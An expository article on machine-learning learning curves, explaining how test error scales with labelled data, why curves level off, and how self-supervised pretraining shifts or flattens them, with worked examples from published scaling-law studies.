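# Self-supervised pretraining and the learning curve: how test error falls with labelled data and why it levels off

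## Training-set size, test error and the three regions of a learning curve

In supervised machine learning, a model learns a task from labelled examples: photographs with the name of the object in them, recordings with a transcript, sentences with a translation. Labels are expensive because a person usually has to supply them, while unlabelled images, audio and text are plentiful. In self-supervised pretraining, a neural network first trains on unlabelled data with targets that come from the data itself, and then trains on the labelled task. It might learn to predict a hidden word from the words around it, or to produce matching internal descriptions for two altered views of one image. Large language models begin this way, as do many models for images, speech and scientific data, usually in the hope that the labelled task will then need fewer labels. How much pretraining helps may depend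 on how many labels are available, so the natural experiment is to vary that number and measure the error.

A learning curve gives a model's test error, meaning its error on examples outside its training set, as a function of n, the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as the model's expected error over the whole population of inputs, averaged over all training sets of size n that could be drawn at random. The averaging matters most at small n, where one lucky draw can change the error a lot. Nobody has the whole population, so experimenters estimate this average using a held-out test set and a few random training sets.

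Many researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot with training steps on the horizontal axis. Viering and Loog call this a training curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, notes that the term is used for curves plotted against sample size, number of iterations or compute. Confusing these curves leads to mistakes, because a model that has stopped improving after its hundredth pass through a fixed data set can still improve a great deal with a larger one.

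A pretrained network can be applied to a labelled task in two ways. Fine-tuning continues to train all of its weights on the labelled examples. Linear evaluation, also called linear probing, keeps the network's features frozen and trains only a small classifier on top. The usual comparison is training from scratch, where the same network starts from random weights. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026), which pretrained a network on altered views of galaxy images, used frozen features because fine-tuning a whole network on few labels risks overfitting, that is, fitting accidents of the training set. However, frozen features cannot adapt to the task. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) used both methods and repeated the fine-tuning with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels, which gives five points on a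 learning curve. Every model was given the same subsets.

Learning curves often follow a power law over a wide range of n, with error equal to B·n^(−β) for positive constants B and β. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log B − β·log n, which is a straight line with slope −β on log-log axes. This is why learning curves are often plotted on those axes. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−β), whether from 100 examples to 200 or from one million to two million.

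### What Hestness and colleagues measured

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research, made this picture standard for deep networks. The researchers used roughly 50 years of GPU time across four domains: machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They used no pretraining, self-supervised or supervised. For each domain, they shuffled a large training set and split it into shards, each about twice the size of the one before, over two to three orders of magnitude. They evaluated all the models on a single validation set that didn't overlap with any shard. At each shard size they searched for the best model size, usually along with batch sizes and learning rates, so the model grew as the data grew. The main curves connect the results of the best model at each shard size.

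From these curves they drew a sketch with three regions. In the small data region, the model does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error stayed near 99.9%, the rate for random guessing, until the training set held roughly 25 images per class. In the power-law region, which comes next, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion. In the final region, that of irreducible error, the curve flattens and more data no longer lowers the error. Zhao and Ren (2026) redraw the sketch in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* and point out that an exponent describes only the middle region.

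The exponents differed widely between domains:

| Task | Training data | Error measure | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | wrong tokens (words or word pieces) | 0.128 |
| Predicting the next word | 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset | cross-entropy | 0.066 to 0.070 |
| Predicting the next character | 0.01% to 4% of the same text | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
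| ImageNet classification | 1 to 800 images per class | top-1 error | 0.309 |
| Speech recognition | shards of 11,940 hours of audio | wrong characters | 0.296 to 0.299 |

Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among its five best guesses. β depends on the measure even within one task. For the same ImageNet models, it was 0.350 for cross-entropy and 0.488 for top-5 error.

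These exponents are lower than the 0.5 or 1 that theory had mostly predicted, and small differences in β greatly change how much data is needed to reduce error. Zhao and Ren derive that halving an error that follows a pure power law takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. That is four times as much for β = 0.5, a little over nine times for the ImageNet exponent, and about 36,000 times for the word-level exponent of 0.066.

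Hestness and colleagues were most struck by how little the choice of model affected the slope. Two quite different recurrent networks for predicting words had nearly the same exponent. Going from two layers to four in one of them reduced accuracy by about 1.5% but did not change the relative gain from extra data. For predicting characters, changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, lowered the whole curve by about 5% but moved the exponent β only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. The two speech systems, which had different encoders and decoders, had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. They concluded that better architectures shift the curve down without making it steeper, and reported no factor that changed the exponent within a domain.

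But architecture does sometimes change the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The data exponent was 0.31 for the network with no built-in treatment of rotation, 0.39 and 0.50 for two others, and 0.75 for the one with the most elaborate treatment. By contrast, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic properties of current language models fix the exponents and that changes in architecture or data alter only the coefficients. The safest reading is that architecture did not change β among the networks that Hestness and colleagues compared, but that building real structure of the problem into the model can change it.

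Viering and Loog's more basic complaint is that the 2017 study tried no rival curve shapes and reported no analysis of how well the power law fitted. They also point out that the straight lines appeared only after heavy tuning at every data size. Some curves do not have three distinct regions. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built a database of learning curves for 28 learning algorithms, mostly classical ones, on 265 sets of tabular data. In about 14% of the curves, the error rose somewhere as data was added, or the improvements did not steadily shrink, by a statistically significant margin. A few showed sudden drops. So a flat stretch is not always the last one. Novikov recounts a similar finding in human learning from 1899, when Bryan and Harter described a "plateau" that people learning telegraphic code eventually got past.

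### Models of fixed size level off early

Test error followed a power law over such a long range only because the model grew with the data. When Hestness and colleagues kept a speech model the same size and added data, the curve flattened much sooner. A model with 1.7 million parameters (adjustable weights) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million stayed close to the main trend up to larger data sets. The full training set held 11,940 hours, so the smallest of these models stopped improving after less than 2% of it.

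Those plateaus came from the size of the models, not from a limit in the audio or the transcripts, because larger models kept improving with the same recordings. Someone who had trained only the 1.7-million-parameter model, however, would have seen a curve that looked exactly like the third region of the sketch. Model size is one of several possible causes of a plateau, and the shape of a single curve does not identify which one is responsible.

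The third region was mostly conjecture. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to reach the irreducible error region for real applications" and had confirmed such a floor only on toy problems. Where the error of their largest models rose above the straight line, they blamed difficult optimisation and exhausted capacity. For the word models, more tuning of batch size and learning rate removed much of the excess error.

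### A formula for the curve

To describe a curve that levels off, the power law needs a constant:

error(n) = E + B·n^(−β)

E is the asymptotic error, the level that a given model and training recipe approach as the number of labelled examples grows without limit. B·n^(−β) is the reducible error, which more labelled data reduces. Viering and Loog report that studies comparing several curve shapes often find this one a good fit, and they consider a nonzero E necessary for any challenging real problem.

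Authors write the learning-curve formula with different letters, and sometimes use the same letter for different quantities. Hestness and colleagues write α·m^(β_g) + γ, where α is B, γ is E and β_g is −β. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, write α + η·n^γ, where α is E, η is B and γ is −β.

If E = 0.05, B = 1 and β = 0.5, the test error is 0.05 + n^(−0.5). With 100 examples, the reducible error is 0.10 and the total is 0.15. With 400 examples, the reducible error is 0.05, equal to E, and the total is 0.10. Beyond 400 examples, the floor makes up most of the error. Raising n from 400 to 10,000, a 25-fold increase in labels, only reduces the total to 0.06.

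On log-log axes, the reducible error in this example is a straight line, but the total error flattens as n grows. The local slope of the total error is −β times the fraction of the error that is still reducible. At n = 400 that fraction is one half, so the slope is −0.25 even though β is 0.5. Fitting a straight line to the total error therefore underestimates β whenever the floor E is above zero.

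The headline exponents from Hestness and colleagues in the table above come from curves fitted to the best models, with no constant in the formula. When the same team fitted translation models of fixed size with a constant, they got exponents of 0.360 and 0.300, compared with 0.128 for the best-model curve. Some of that difference may come from model size, which varies along the best-model curve. For language models, Liu and Gore cite data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 from two fits to the same family of models, both with a constant, whereas the 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues found 0.066 for predicting words. The networks and text also differed, but omitting the constant could explain part of the gap. For example, a curve with β = 0.28 and only a quarter of its error still reducible has a slope of −0.07 on a log-log plot.

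Pretraining, or any other change to the training recipe, can alter the curve through B, β or E. A change in each affects the data multiplier r differently. This multiplier is how many times more labelled data a model trained from scratch needs to match the pretrained one. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of self-supervised pretraining on text in this way, by working out how much data a network of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch.

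Suppose first that pretraining has the same effect as multiplying the number of labelled examples by 4, whatever the size of the training set. With n examples, the pretrained model's reducible error is then (4n)^(−0.5), or 0.5·n^(−0.5), which is half that of a model without pretraining. B halves, E stays at 0.05, and reducible error equals E at n = 100 instead of n = 400. In general, a multiplier r changes B to B·r^(−β), so the same fourfold saving in labels lowers reducible error much less on a shallow curve. With β = 0.066, the reduction would be only about 9%.

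Other changes affect the learning curve differently. The table compares halving B, using a steeper exponent and lowering the floor, each starting from the same example. The multipliers are in brackets.

| Curve | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,600 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: 0.05 + n^(−0.5) | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| Smaller B: 0.05 + 0.5·n^(−0.5) | 0.100 (4) | 0.075 (4) | 0.063 (4) | 0.055 (4) |
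| Larger β: 0.05 + n^(−0.6) | 0.113 (2.5) | 0.077 (3.3) | 0.062 (4.4) | 0.054 (6.3) |
| Lower E: 0.03 + n^(−0.5) | 0.130 (1.6) | 0.080 (2.8) | 0.055 (25) | 0.040 (none) |

With a smaller B, the advantage in error shrinks from 0.050 at 100 examples to 0.005 at 10,000, even though the label multiplier stays the same. It would be a mistake to conclude from the narrowing gap that pretraining had stopped helping. With a larger β, the multiplier grows with n. A lower E has the largest effect in the long run. Past 2,500 examples, the improved model's error is below 0.05, which the other model cannot reach with any amount of labelled data, so no multiplier exists.

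The rows for smaller B and larger β are also hard to tell apart. From 400 examples upwards they differ by at most 0.002, which is less than the scatter between repeated training runs in many experiments. Hoiem and colleagues found the same problem with real image classifiers. The formula fitted their curves very well, but small disturbances in the data changed E, B and β together, and they advise against comparing the three individually across curves.

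### Labelled examples and pretraining examples

A study of pretraining can plot test error against the number of labelled examples, n, or the number of pretraining examples, p. Error usually falls as either number grows, and may level off in both cases. Papers describe the two plateaus in much the same words, although the plateaus have different causes and remedies.

*A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* (2021) works along the second axis. The pretraining there was supervised, on computer-generated images with known labels, and the error on the real task after fine-tuning fell as a power law in the number of those images, down to a limit that the paper calls the transfer gap. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took over a formula with both axes from that work and applied it to text. The pretraining in this case was self-supervised. With n for the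 number of fine-tuning examples, it is

error(p, n) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·n^(−β) + E

For any fixed amount of pretraining, the bracket is a constant that takes the place of B. More pretraining shrinks the bracket towards G, the transfer gap, but never below it. The whole first term shrinks towards zero as fine-tuning data increases, leaving only E.

If G = 0.4 in the running example, with E = 0.05 and β = 0.5, then 100 labels leave an error of 0.05 + 0.4/10 = 0.09 even with unlimited pretraining. A plot of error against p flattens there, but 0.09 is not the floor of the task, because 10,000 labels would lower the error to 0.054. Barnett's fits for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters gave gaps from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for biographies from a fictional universe, so how soon more pretraining stops helping depends heavily on the target.

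The formula also assumes that β and E are the same for every p, since pretraining enters only through the bracket. A good fit shows that this assumption is compatible with the data over the range tested, but it cannot show that pretraining leaves the floor, E, unchanged, because the formula does not let E vary with p. Barnett compared several forms and concedes that others could well predict the data better.

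Experiments that reduce the number of labels mostly keep p fixed. *jBOT* (2026), a study of particle jets (sprays of particles produced in collisions), compared self-supervised models with models trained from scratch at several label counts and found the largest gains when labels were few, for example at 10%. But the models fine-tuned on 10% of the labels had been pretrained on the full training set without its labels, as the paper notes. The result applies to a laboratory with many recorded jets and few labels. It provides little evidence about a laboratory that has recorded only a tenth as many jets, since that laboratory would also have less data for pretraining.

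The two axes are even harder to separate in language modelling, because the targets come from the training text itself. The word-level curves of Hestness and colleagues therefore have raw text on the horizontal axis and involve no human labels. Language modelling was itself the task at the time, but today the same curve would describe the pretraining stage of a system built for something else. Its exponent would not directly show how that system's error falls with labelled examples.

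### Asymptotic error and Bayes error

The word "irreducible" is ambiguous in another way. Even a perfect predictor makes mistakes if the inputs do not determine the answer. Suppose one handwritten digit in ten is so blurred that it is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and the rest are clear. The best possible predictor will then get half of the blurred digits wrong, or 5% of all digits. This 5% is the Bayes error, the lowest error any predictor could achieve from the given inputs. Only a change to the task, such as sharper scans, can lower it.

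The asymptotic error E depends on the model and its training recipe as well as the task. Novikov distinguishes the Bayes risk, which is the smallest attainable risk (expected loss), from the smallest risk attainable within a given class of models, which can never be lower. E can be higher than both, since training may fail to find the best model in the class even with unlimited data. Larger models did better than the 1.7-million-parameter speech model on the same task, so that model's E was clearly well above the Bayes error. Pretraining on other data does not change the Bayes error of the labelled task, but experiments are needed to determine whether it lowers E.

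Usage in the literature is inconsistent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh refer to the irreducible loss "for the given architecture and dataset", which is E. In *Effective Frontiers* (2026), the irreducible part is the Bayes error of the data distribution, which does not depend on the architecture. Barnett calls E the intrinsic entropy of the fine-tuning text, which would also make it a property of the data, but the fits come from a single model, whose curve approaches that model's own asymptotic error. Hestness and colleagues group Bayes error, mislabelled examples and other causes of imperfect generalisation in one region of their sketch.

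Liu and Gore estimate these quantities separately. For each language model in a family, they first estimate a saturation loss, the value that the curve approaches as training continues. This loss corresponds to E, and it falls as the network gets wider and deeper. They then fit the saturation losses across models with the formula c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀, where m is the width of the network and ℓ its number of layers. L₀ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network, and they identify it with the entropy of the text, the counterpart of Bayes error for this kind of loss. L₀ is always an extrapolation, because nobody can train an infinitely large network.

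For tasks that people can do, Hestness and colleagues suggest a cruder check, which is to compare the model's error with that of people who see only the same inputs. If the people make fewer errors, the model's error is still above the Bayes error, even if its learning curve has levelled off.

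## The view that pretraining acts like extra labelled data

A network trained on English text has already learned some of what it needs for Python code, since comments and function names are mostly in English. The data multiplier r measures this benefit as an equivalent increase in the number of training examples. With n examples, the pretrained model's error is E + B·(r·n)^(−β), the same error a model trained from scratch would reach with r·n examples.

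Almost any improvement can be expressed as extra labelled data, as long as the error stays above E. The view is informative only if r depends on n in some simple way. Once E is subtracted, the two curves are parallel on log-log axes if r is constant, and the pretrained curve is flatter if r shrinks as labels accumulate. Published laws differ on which happens.

### Effective data in transfer from English to Python

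Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in three ways: on Python alone, on 24 billion characters of ordinary text and then Python, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages and then Python. They varied both model size and the amount of Python by about four orders of magnitude. The effective data transferred, T, is how much more Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to match the fine-tuned model's loss.

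The Python task was also to predict the next token, so both stages were self-supervised, and n counts characters of code, not human labels. The researchers say it is unclear how far the findings carry over to supervised tasks.

When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

T = k·n^a·N^b

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. Here a and b replace the paper's α and β because β is already the exponent of the learning curve. For transfer from text to Python, k = 1.9 × 10⁴, a = 0.18 and b = 0.38.

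For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 774 and n^0.18 is about 9.7, so T is about 142 million characters, or 470 times the Python actually used. Hernandez and colleagues label the multiplier as approximately 1,000 on their plot of this case. Some disagreement is expected, because that value comes from one pair of curves, while the formula is a single fit to many model and data sizes. Still, a factor of two suggests that multipliers can't be read very precisely from such curves.

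The case for treating pretraining as extra data is strong. A formula with only three constants fits the results over more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. This view also explains why, with a fixed amount of Python, pretrained models kept improving as they got larger, while models trained from scratch ran out of data and stopped improving. According to the formula, a model ten times as large gets 2.4 times as much effective data from pretraining.

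Stray Python in the text corpus could have produced a similar result, so the researchers tested for it. Before fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well on Python as if 0.3% of the text had been Python. The researchers then added 0.3% Python to the corpus. If stray Python had been the whole explanation, this would have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose 4.5-fold, which suggests that most of the original benefit came from text.

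### A flatter curve, not a parallel one

Hernandez and colleagues describe pretraining as multiplying the fine-tuning data set, and they note that the multiplier, r, falls as that data set grows. When T is much larger than n, r is about T/n, which is k·N^b·n^(−0.82), so each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data cuts the multiplier by a factor of 6.6. For the 40-million-parameter model, the formula gives a multiplier of about 470 at 300,000 characters of fine-tuning data, 72 at 3 million and 11 at 30 million.

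The effect on the learning curve follows directly. In this range nearly all of the effective data is T, which grows only as n^0.18. Ten times as much Python moves the pretrained model only 1.5 times as far along the from-scratch curve. If that curve is E + B·n^(−β), and K stands for k·N^b, the pretrained curve is

error(n) = E + B·K^(−β)·n^(−0.18β)

The exponent after pretraining is less than a fifth of the from-scratch exponent. With β = 0.5, as in the running example, ten times as much labelled data removes 68% of the reducible error from scratch but only 19% after pretraining. The pretrained model starts with much lower error and then improves slowly, so treating pretraining as extra labelled data gives the right level for the curve but a misleading slope.

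Pretraining on the mix of text and code gave k = 2.1 × 10⁵ and a = 0.096, with the same b. For the same model and 300,000 characters of Python, the multiplier is about 1,800 instead of 470, but it shrinks even faster, eightfold for each tenfold increase in n. In these two fits, the learning curve is flatter when the pretraining data match the task better.

The flatter exponent is derived from the law rather than measured. Hernandez and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for their from-scratch runs, so the derivation assumes a power law. They also limit the law to a low-data regime, where n is at most a tenth of the Python needed to get within about 1% of the loss that unlimited Python would give. The fit breaks down beyond that because the curves nearly coincide, so a tiny difference in loss becomes a large difference in estimated data, and because the researchers had done little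 tuning. With plentiful Python, small models did worse when pretrained than when trained from scratch.

Training on the smallest data sets finished before the learning rate had warmed up to its full value. This could have distorted the loss where the multipliers are largest.

### A constant multiplier in the experiments with synthetic images

The work on computer-generated images that supplied Barnett's formula leads to a different rule. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, fine-tuned all the weights of their image networks on real photographs after supervised pretraining on rendered scenes. In one experiment they varied both the number of rendered images, p, and the number of labelled photographs, n, which ran from 2% to 64% of ImageNet. Their law is

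error(p, n) = δ·(γ + p^(−α))·n^(−β)

This is the formula from the previous section with A = δ, G = δγ and E = 0. E was set to zero because the error was still falling in a straight line on log-log axes. The fit gave α = 0.544, β = 0.322, γ = 0.478 and δ = 41.8.

To find the multiplier, suppose as they do that training from scratch gives B·n^(−β) with the same β. A from-scratch model with r·n labels matches the pretrained one when

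B·(r·n)^(−β) = δ·(γ + p^(−α))·n^(−β)

The factor n^(−β) cancels, leaving r = [B / (δ·(γ + p^(−α)))]^(1/β), which does not depend on n. A model pretrained on a given set of rendered images therefore has the same multiplier with 25,000 labelled photographs as with 800,000. Under the effective-data law, this 32-fold increase in labels would cut the multiplier by a factor of 17.

Mikami and colleagues derived this form from three requirements. The error should vanish with unlimited fine-tuning data, level off at a constant with unlimited pretraining data, and follow a power law in n when there is no pretraining. These requirements are reasonable, but the multiplier need not be constant to meet them. The effective-data law can meet all three if its constant k is zero without pretraining and grows towards a limit as p increases. The multiplier is constant because Mikami and colleagues also chose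 to let pretraining change only the coefficient of n^(−β).

They also derived a theoretical upper bound on the error with the same multiplicative form. It applies to a two-layer network trained by a simplified procedure that penalises changes to the pretrained weights. The whole network can adapt, so enough fine-tuning data can correct what pretraining got wrong. In earlier bounds for networks with frozen features, the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning add instead of multiplying. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, it does not establish the exact shape of the curve.

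The fit to the photographs looks excellent, but it only weakly tests whether r is constant. Increasing the number of rendered images from 1,000 to 64,000, the range in most of the experiments, lowers the fitted value of the bracket only from 0.501 to 0.480, which has the same effect as using 1.14 times as many photographs. The resulting lines are so close together that they would look parallel under almost any rule.

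These constants also can't give the multiplier over training from scratch. At p = 0 the formula gives an infinite error, and the usual fix, replacing p with p + 1, predicts an impossible error of about 235% for 2% of ImageNet. An independent comparison gives the view slightly more support. The exponent of 0.322 is close to the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues found for ImageNet without pretraining, as a parallel shift would require, although the networks and tuning differed.

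### What the transfer gap measures

In the law for synthetic images, if the number of labelled images n is fixed and the number of pretraining images p grows, the error levels off at C = δγ·n^(−β), which Mikami and colleagues call the transfer gap. In their fit, the gap is an error of about 0.76 when n is 2% of ImageNet and 0.25 when n is 64%.

The gap depends on the model as well as the data. In tests using 1% of the labels in each real data set, the gap shrank roughly as a power law in model size. Scenes with several objects, varied lighting and varied backgrounds also reduced it. Textured objects did not, perhaps because the networks learned to recognise objects by texture and neglected shape. A practitioner who finds a large gap should therefore change the images or the network before rendering more images of the same kind. *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational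 Materials Databases* (2024) applies the same power law with a gap to three case studies in materials science, where models pretrain on simulated properties and then predict measured ones.

Barnett's self-supervised experiments used 15 checkpoints from the pretraining of one language model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Each checkpoint was fine-tuned on ten amounts of text from each of five data sets, making 750 runs. Here, "transfer gap" means G itself, without the factor n^(−β).

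For each fit, the last column of the table gives how many times more fine-tuning text the final checkpoint would need to match a model with unlimited further pretraining. This factor is [(A·p^(−α) + G)/G]^(1/β) at the final p.

| Fine-tuning data | G (standard error) | β | Value of unlimited further pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from a fictional universe | 2.570 (0.18) | 0.123 | 1.2 times the data |
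| Statistics textbook | 1.305 (0.26) | 0.126 | 1.8 times |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 (0.11) | 0.159 | 3.4 times |
| House cat genome | 0.548 (0.02) | 0.228 | 1.1 times |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 (0.04) | 0.059 | 40 times |

For the fictional biographies, further pretraining would have helped very little, and continuing it indefinitely would have helped only about as much as adding a fifth more text. For mathematics papers, further pretraining would still have helped a great deal. The 95% interval for that gap runs from 0.00 to 0.17, so the fit is also compatible with no limit.

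A small G does not always mean that the two kinds of data are similar. The cat genome's gap is smaller than the textbook's, which Barnett attributes to the sequence having little learnable structure. The genome's E is 2.677, the highest of the five. The Enron emails are harder to reconcile with reading G as a distance between data sets, because they were in Pythia's pretraining data, yet their gap is more than three times that of mathematics papers written after those data were collected.

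The experiments do not establish that the multiplier is constant either. They included no from-scratch runs, and the fine-tuning sets held between 10 and 1,100 tokens, at most a page or two of text. Barnett fitted five formulas to the smaller runs and compared how well they predicted the larger ones. On the fictional biographies, the chosen law had a root-mean-square error of 0.1264. Replacing n with n plus a constant, as if every checkpoint began with a stock of extra examples, gave 0.1249. Removing E left the error at 0.1264. These data therefore cannot distinguish a constant multiplier from a shrinking one, and they provide almost no evidence about the floor.

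An appendix compares the law with that of Hernandez and colleagues by solving for how much data a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. The printed solution seems to contain an algebraic error, because it implies that pretraining reduces the effective data. The correct solution is r = [(A + G)/(A·p^(−α) + G)]^(1/β), which again does not depend on n.

### Tests on translation, summarisation and more kinds of text

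Both sets of language experiments used next-token prediction as the target task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied tasks with real labelled pairs. They pretrained language models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on unlabelled text in two languages, then fine-tuned them to translate or summarise, with up to 20 million or so examples. Their law is

error(X, n) = A·X^(−α)·n^(−β) + E

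where X is either the size of the model or the number of pretraining tokens. It has no transfer gap, so unlimited pretraining would bring the error all the way down to E.

For a law of this form, doubling X is worth 2^(α/β) times as many labelled examples, whatever n is. Applying this to the fits for fine-tuning all the weights gives:

| Task | β | Value of doubling the pretraining data | Value of doubling the model |
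|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.15 | 2.6 times the labels | 11 times |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.14 | 2.3 times | 5.4 times |
| Summarisation in four languages | 0.087 | 2.4 times | 6.8 times |

On supervised tasks, too, pretraining can replace a lot of labelled data, and a larger model helps more than a longer pretraining run. The values in the pretraining column may be somewhat too high, because Zhang and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints from a single run instead of models pretrained separately on less text, which they acknowledge is not ideal. The amounts of pretraining data also differed by a factor of only 2.5 to 3.4, too little to reveal a gap that appears later.

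They compared this law with an additive one, A·X^(−α) + B·n^(−β) + E. In the additive law, more pretraining lowers the floor but does not change B, so the multiplier grows with n.

When X was model size, the multiplicative law usually predicted held-out results better than the additive law. When X was the amount of pretraining data, the two were nearly tied. For English–German, the average error over three fine-tuning methods was 0.0068 for the multiplicative law and 0.0069 for the additive one. When all the weights were fine-tuned, the additive law was more accurate on two of the three tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) chose an additive law for image classifiers, with separate terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data. Their pretraining appears to have been supervised, since they sampled the images by category.

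The multiplicative law has since done well in a larger test. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,500 fine-tuning runs on 12 kinds of text, with five model sizes and between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. Both pretraining and fine-tuning were self-supervised. The multiplicative law had a mean relative error of 0.89%, compared with 1.36% for the additive law. When fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and 3 million tokens, it predicted the results for larger models with more data to within about 2%. But X was again model size. The larger models had also pretrained on more text, at about 100 tokens per parameter, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining data.

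Their exponents also show that counting in examples stops being useful when extra data barely reduces the loss. For a set of mathematics problems unlike the pretraining text, the exponents were 0.06 for model size and 0.19 for data, so making the model ten times as large reduced the loss about as much as doubling the fine-tuning data. For Wikipedia they were 0.13 and 0.02, and the same calculation gives a factor of about three million. This factor is so large because the models had already learned most of what they could from Wikipedia, so extra articles had little value.

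None of this shows whether the multiplier is constant or shrinks. In the low-data regime, the effective-data law of Hernandez and colleagues, like the law of Zhang and colleagues, gives the pretrained error as a product of a power of N and a power of n, plus a constant. Both predict parallel curves for pretrained models of different sizes. The laws differ in how steep those curves are compared with the from-scratch curve, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bethune and colleagues measured.

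### A fixed stock of examples

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, take the idea of extra data more literally. They suppose that pretraining leaves a model with a fixed amount of knowledge about the task, which they call the pre-learned data size, S:

error(n) = B/(S + n^β) + E

If S is zero, this is the ordinary learning curve. Comparing the curve for nonzero S with the ordinary one gives r = (1 + S/n^β)^(1/β). When there are few labels, r falls almost in proportion to 1/n, because S stays fixed as n grows, and it approaches 1 when there are many.

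They fine-tuned 30 language models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on translation, summarisation and instruction-following. The training sets ranged from 200 examples to 1.6 million. On log-log axes, many curves started out shallow, became steeper and then straightened. A power law plus a constant cannot produce this shape, because its slope can only flatten as the training set grows. The new formula had an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for a generalised form of the ordinary curve with the same number of fitted constants.

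This is good evidence that the ordinary curve doesn't fit when labels are few, but weaker evidence that pretraining acts like extra labelled examples. Curves for models trained from scratch can also start flat, as in the small data region that Hestness and colleagues described. Lin and colleagues also infer S from the bend in the pretrained curve, not from a comparison with training from scratch.

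The effective-data law can produce the same bend. Its full multiplier is r = 1 + K·n^(a−1). With a = 1 the multiplier is constant, and with a = 0 pretraining adds a fixed number of examples. The measured values of a, 0.18 and 0.096, are much closer to 0, so for transfer to Python, at least, pretraining seems to act more like adding examples than like multiplying them.

### Telling a constant multiplier from a shrinking one

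The rules differ clearly once n has changed enough. The table uses the running example, where the from-scratch error is 0.05 + n^(−0.5), and sets the multiplier to 16 at 100 labels under every rule. Multipliers are in brackets.

| Rule | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.150 | 0.082 | 0.060 |
| Constant multiplier | 0.075 (16) | 0.058 (16) | 0.053 (16) |
| Effective-data law, a = 0.18 | 0.075 (16) | 0.067 (3.3) | 0.059 (1.3) |
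| Fixed stock of 1,500 examples | 0.075 (16) | 0.070 (2.5) | 0.059 (1.15) |

With 1,000 labels, a constant multiplier predicts an error about 0.01 lower than the other two rules do, a difference that many experiments could detect. The errors predicted by the effective-data law and a fixed stock never differ by more than 0.003, so telling these two rules apart would take many repeated runs.

A decisive experiment would train the same network with and without pretraining on nested subsets of one labelled data set, ranging in size by at least a factor of 100, and tune both versions at every size. It would then measure r at each n and plot log r against log n. A constant multiplier would give a horizontal line. In the low-data regime, the effective-data law for text to Python would give a slope of −0.82, and a fixed stock of extra data would give −1. A rising line would suggest that pretraining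 had made the curve steeper or lowered its floor.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), which studies mixing pretraining data back into fine-tuning, converts a training method's loss into an equivalent amount of target data. It fits a power law to the loss of a reference method as target data grows, then uses that curve to find how much data the reference method would need to match another method's loss. The ratio of two such amounts is the gain in data efficiency. To measure the effect of pretraining, the reference method has to be training from scratch. A ratio measured at one n doesn't show how the gain changes with n, and the conversion is unreliable where the reference curve is nearly flat.

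The from-scratch runs also need far more labels than the pretrained ones. Checking a multiplier of 16 at 10,000 labels takes 160,000 labels, and checking the multiplier of 470 from the Python example takes about 140 million characters. Extrapolating the from-scratch curve instead would require assumptions about its exponent and floor, which the experiment is supposed to test. The experiment is therefore better suited to tasks where labels are cheap, such as those that use simulators.

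In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a growing computing budget between model size and training data. They trained models to classify simulated particle jets, some from scratch and some after supervised pretraining on other simulated jets. For the models trained from scratch, the best amount of training data grew as the budget to the power 0.483.

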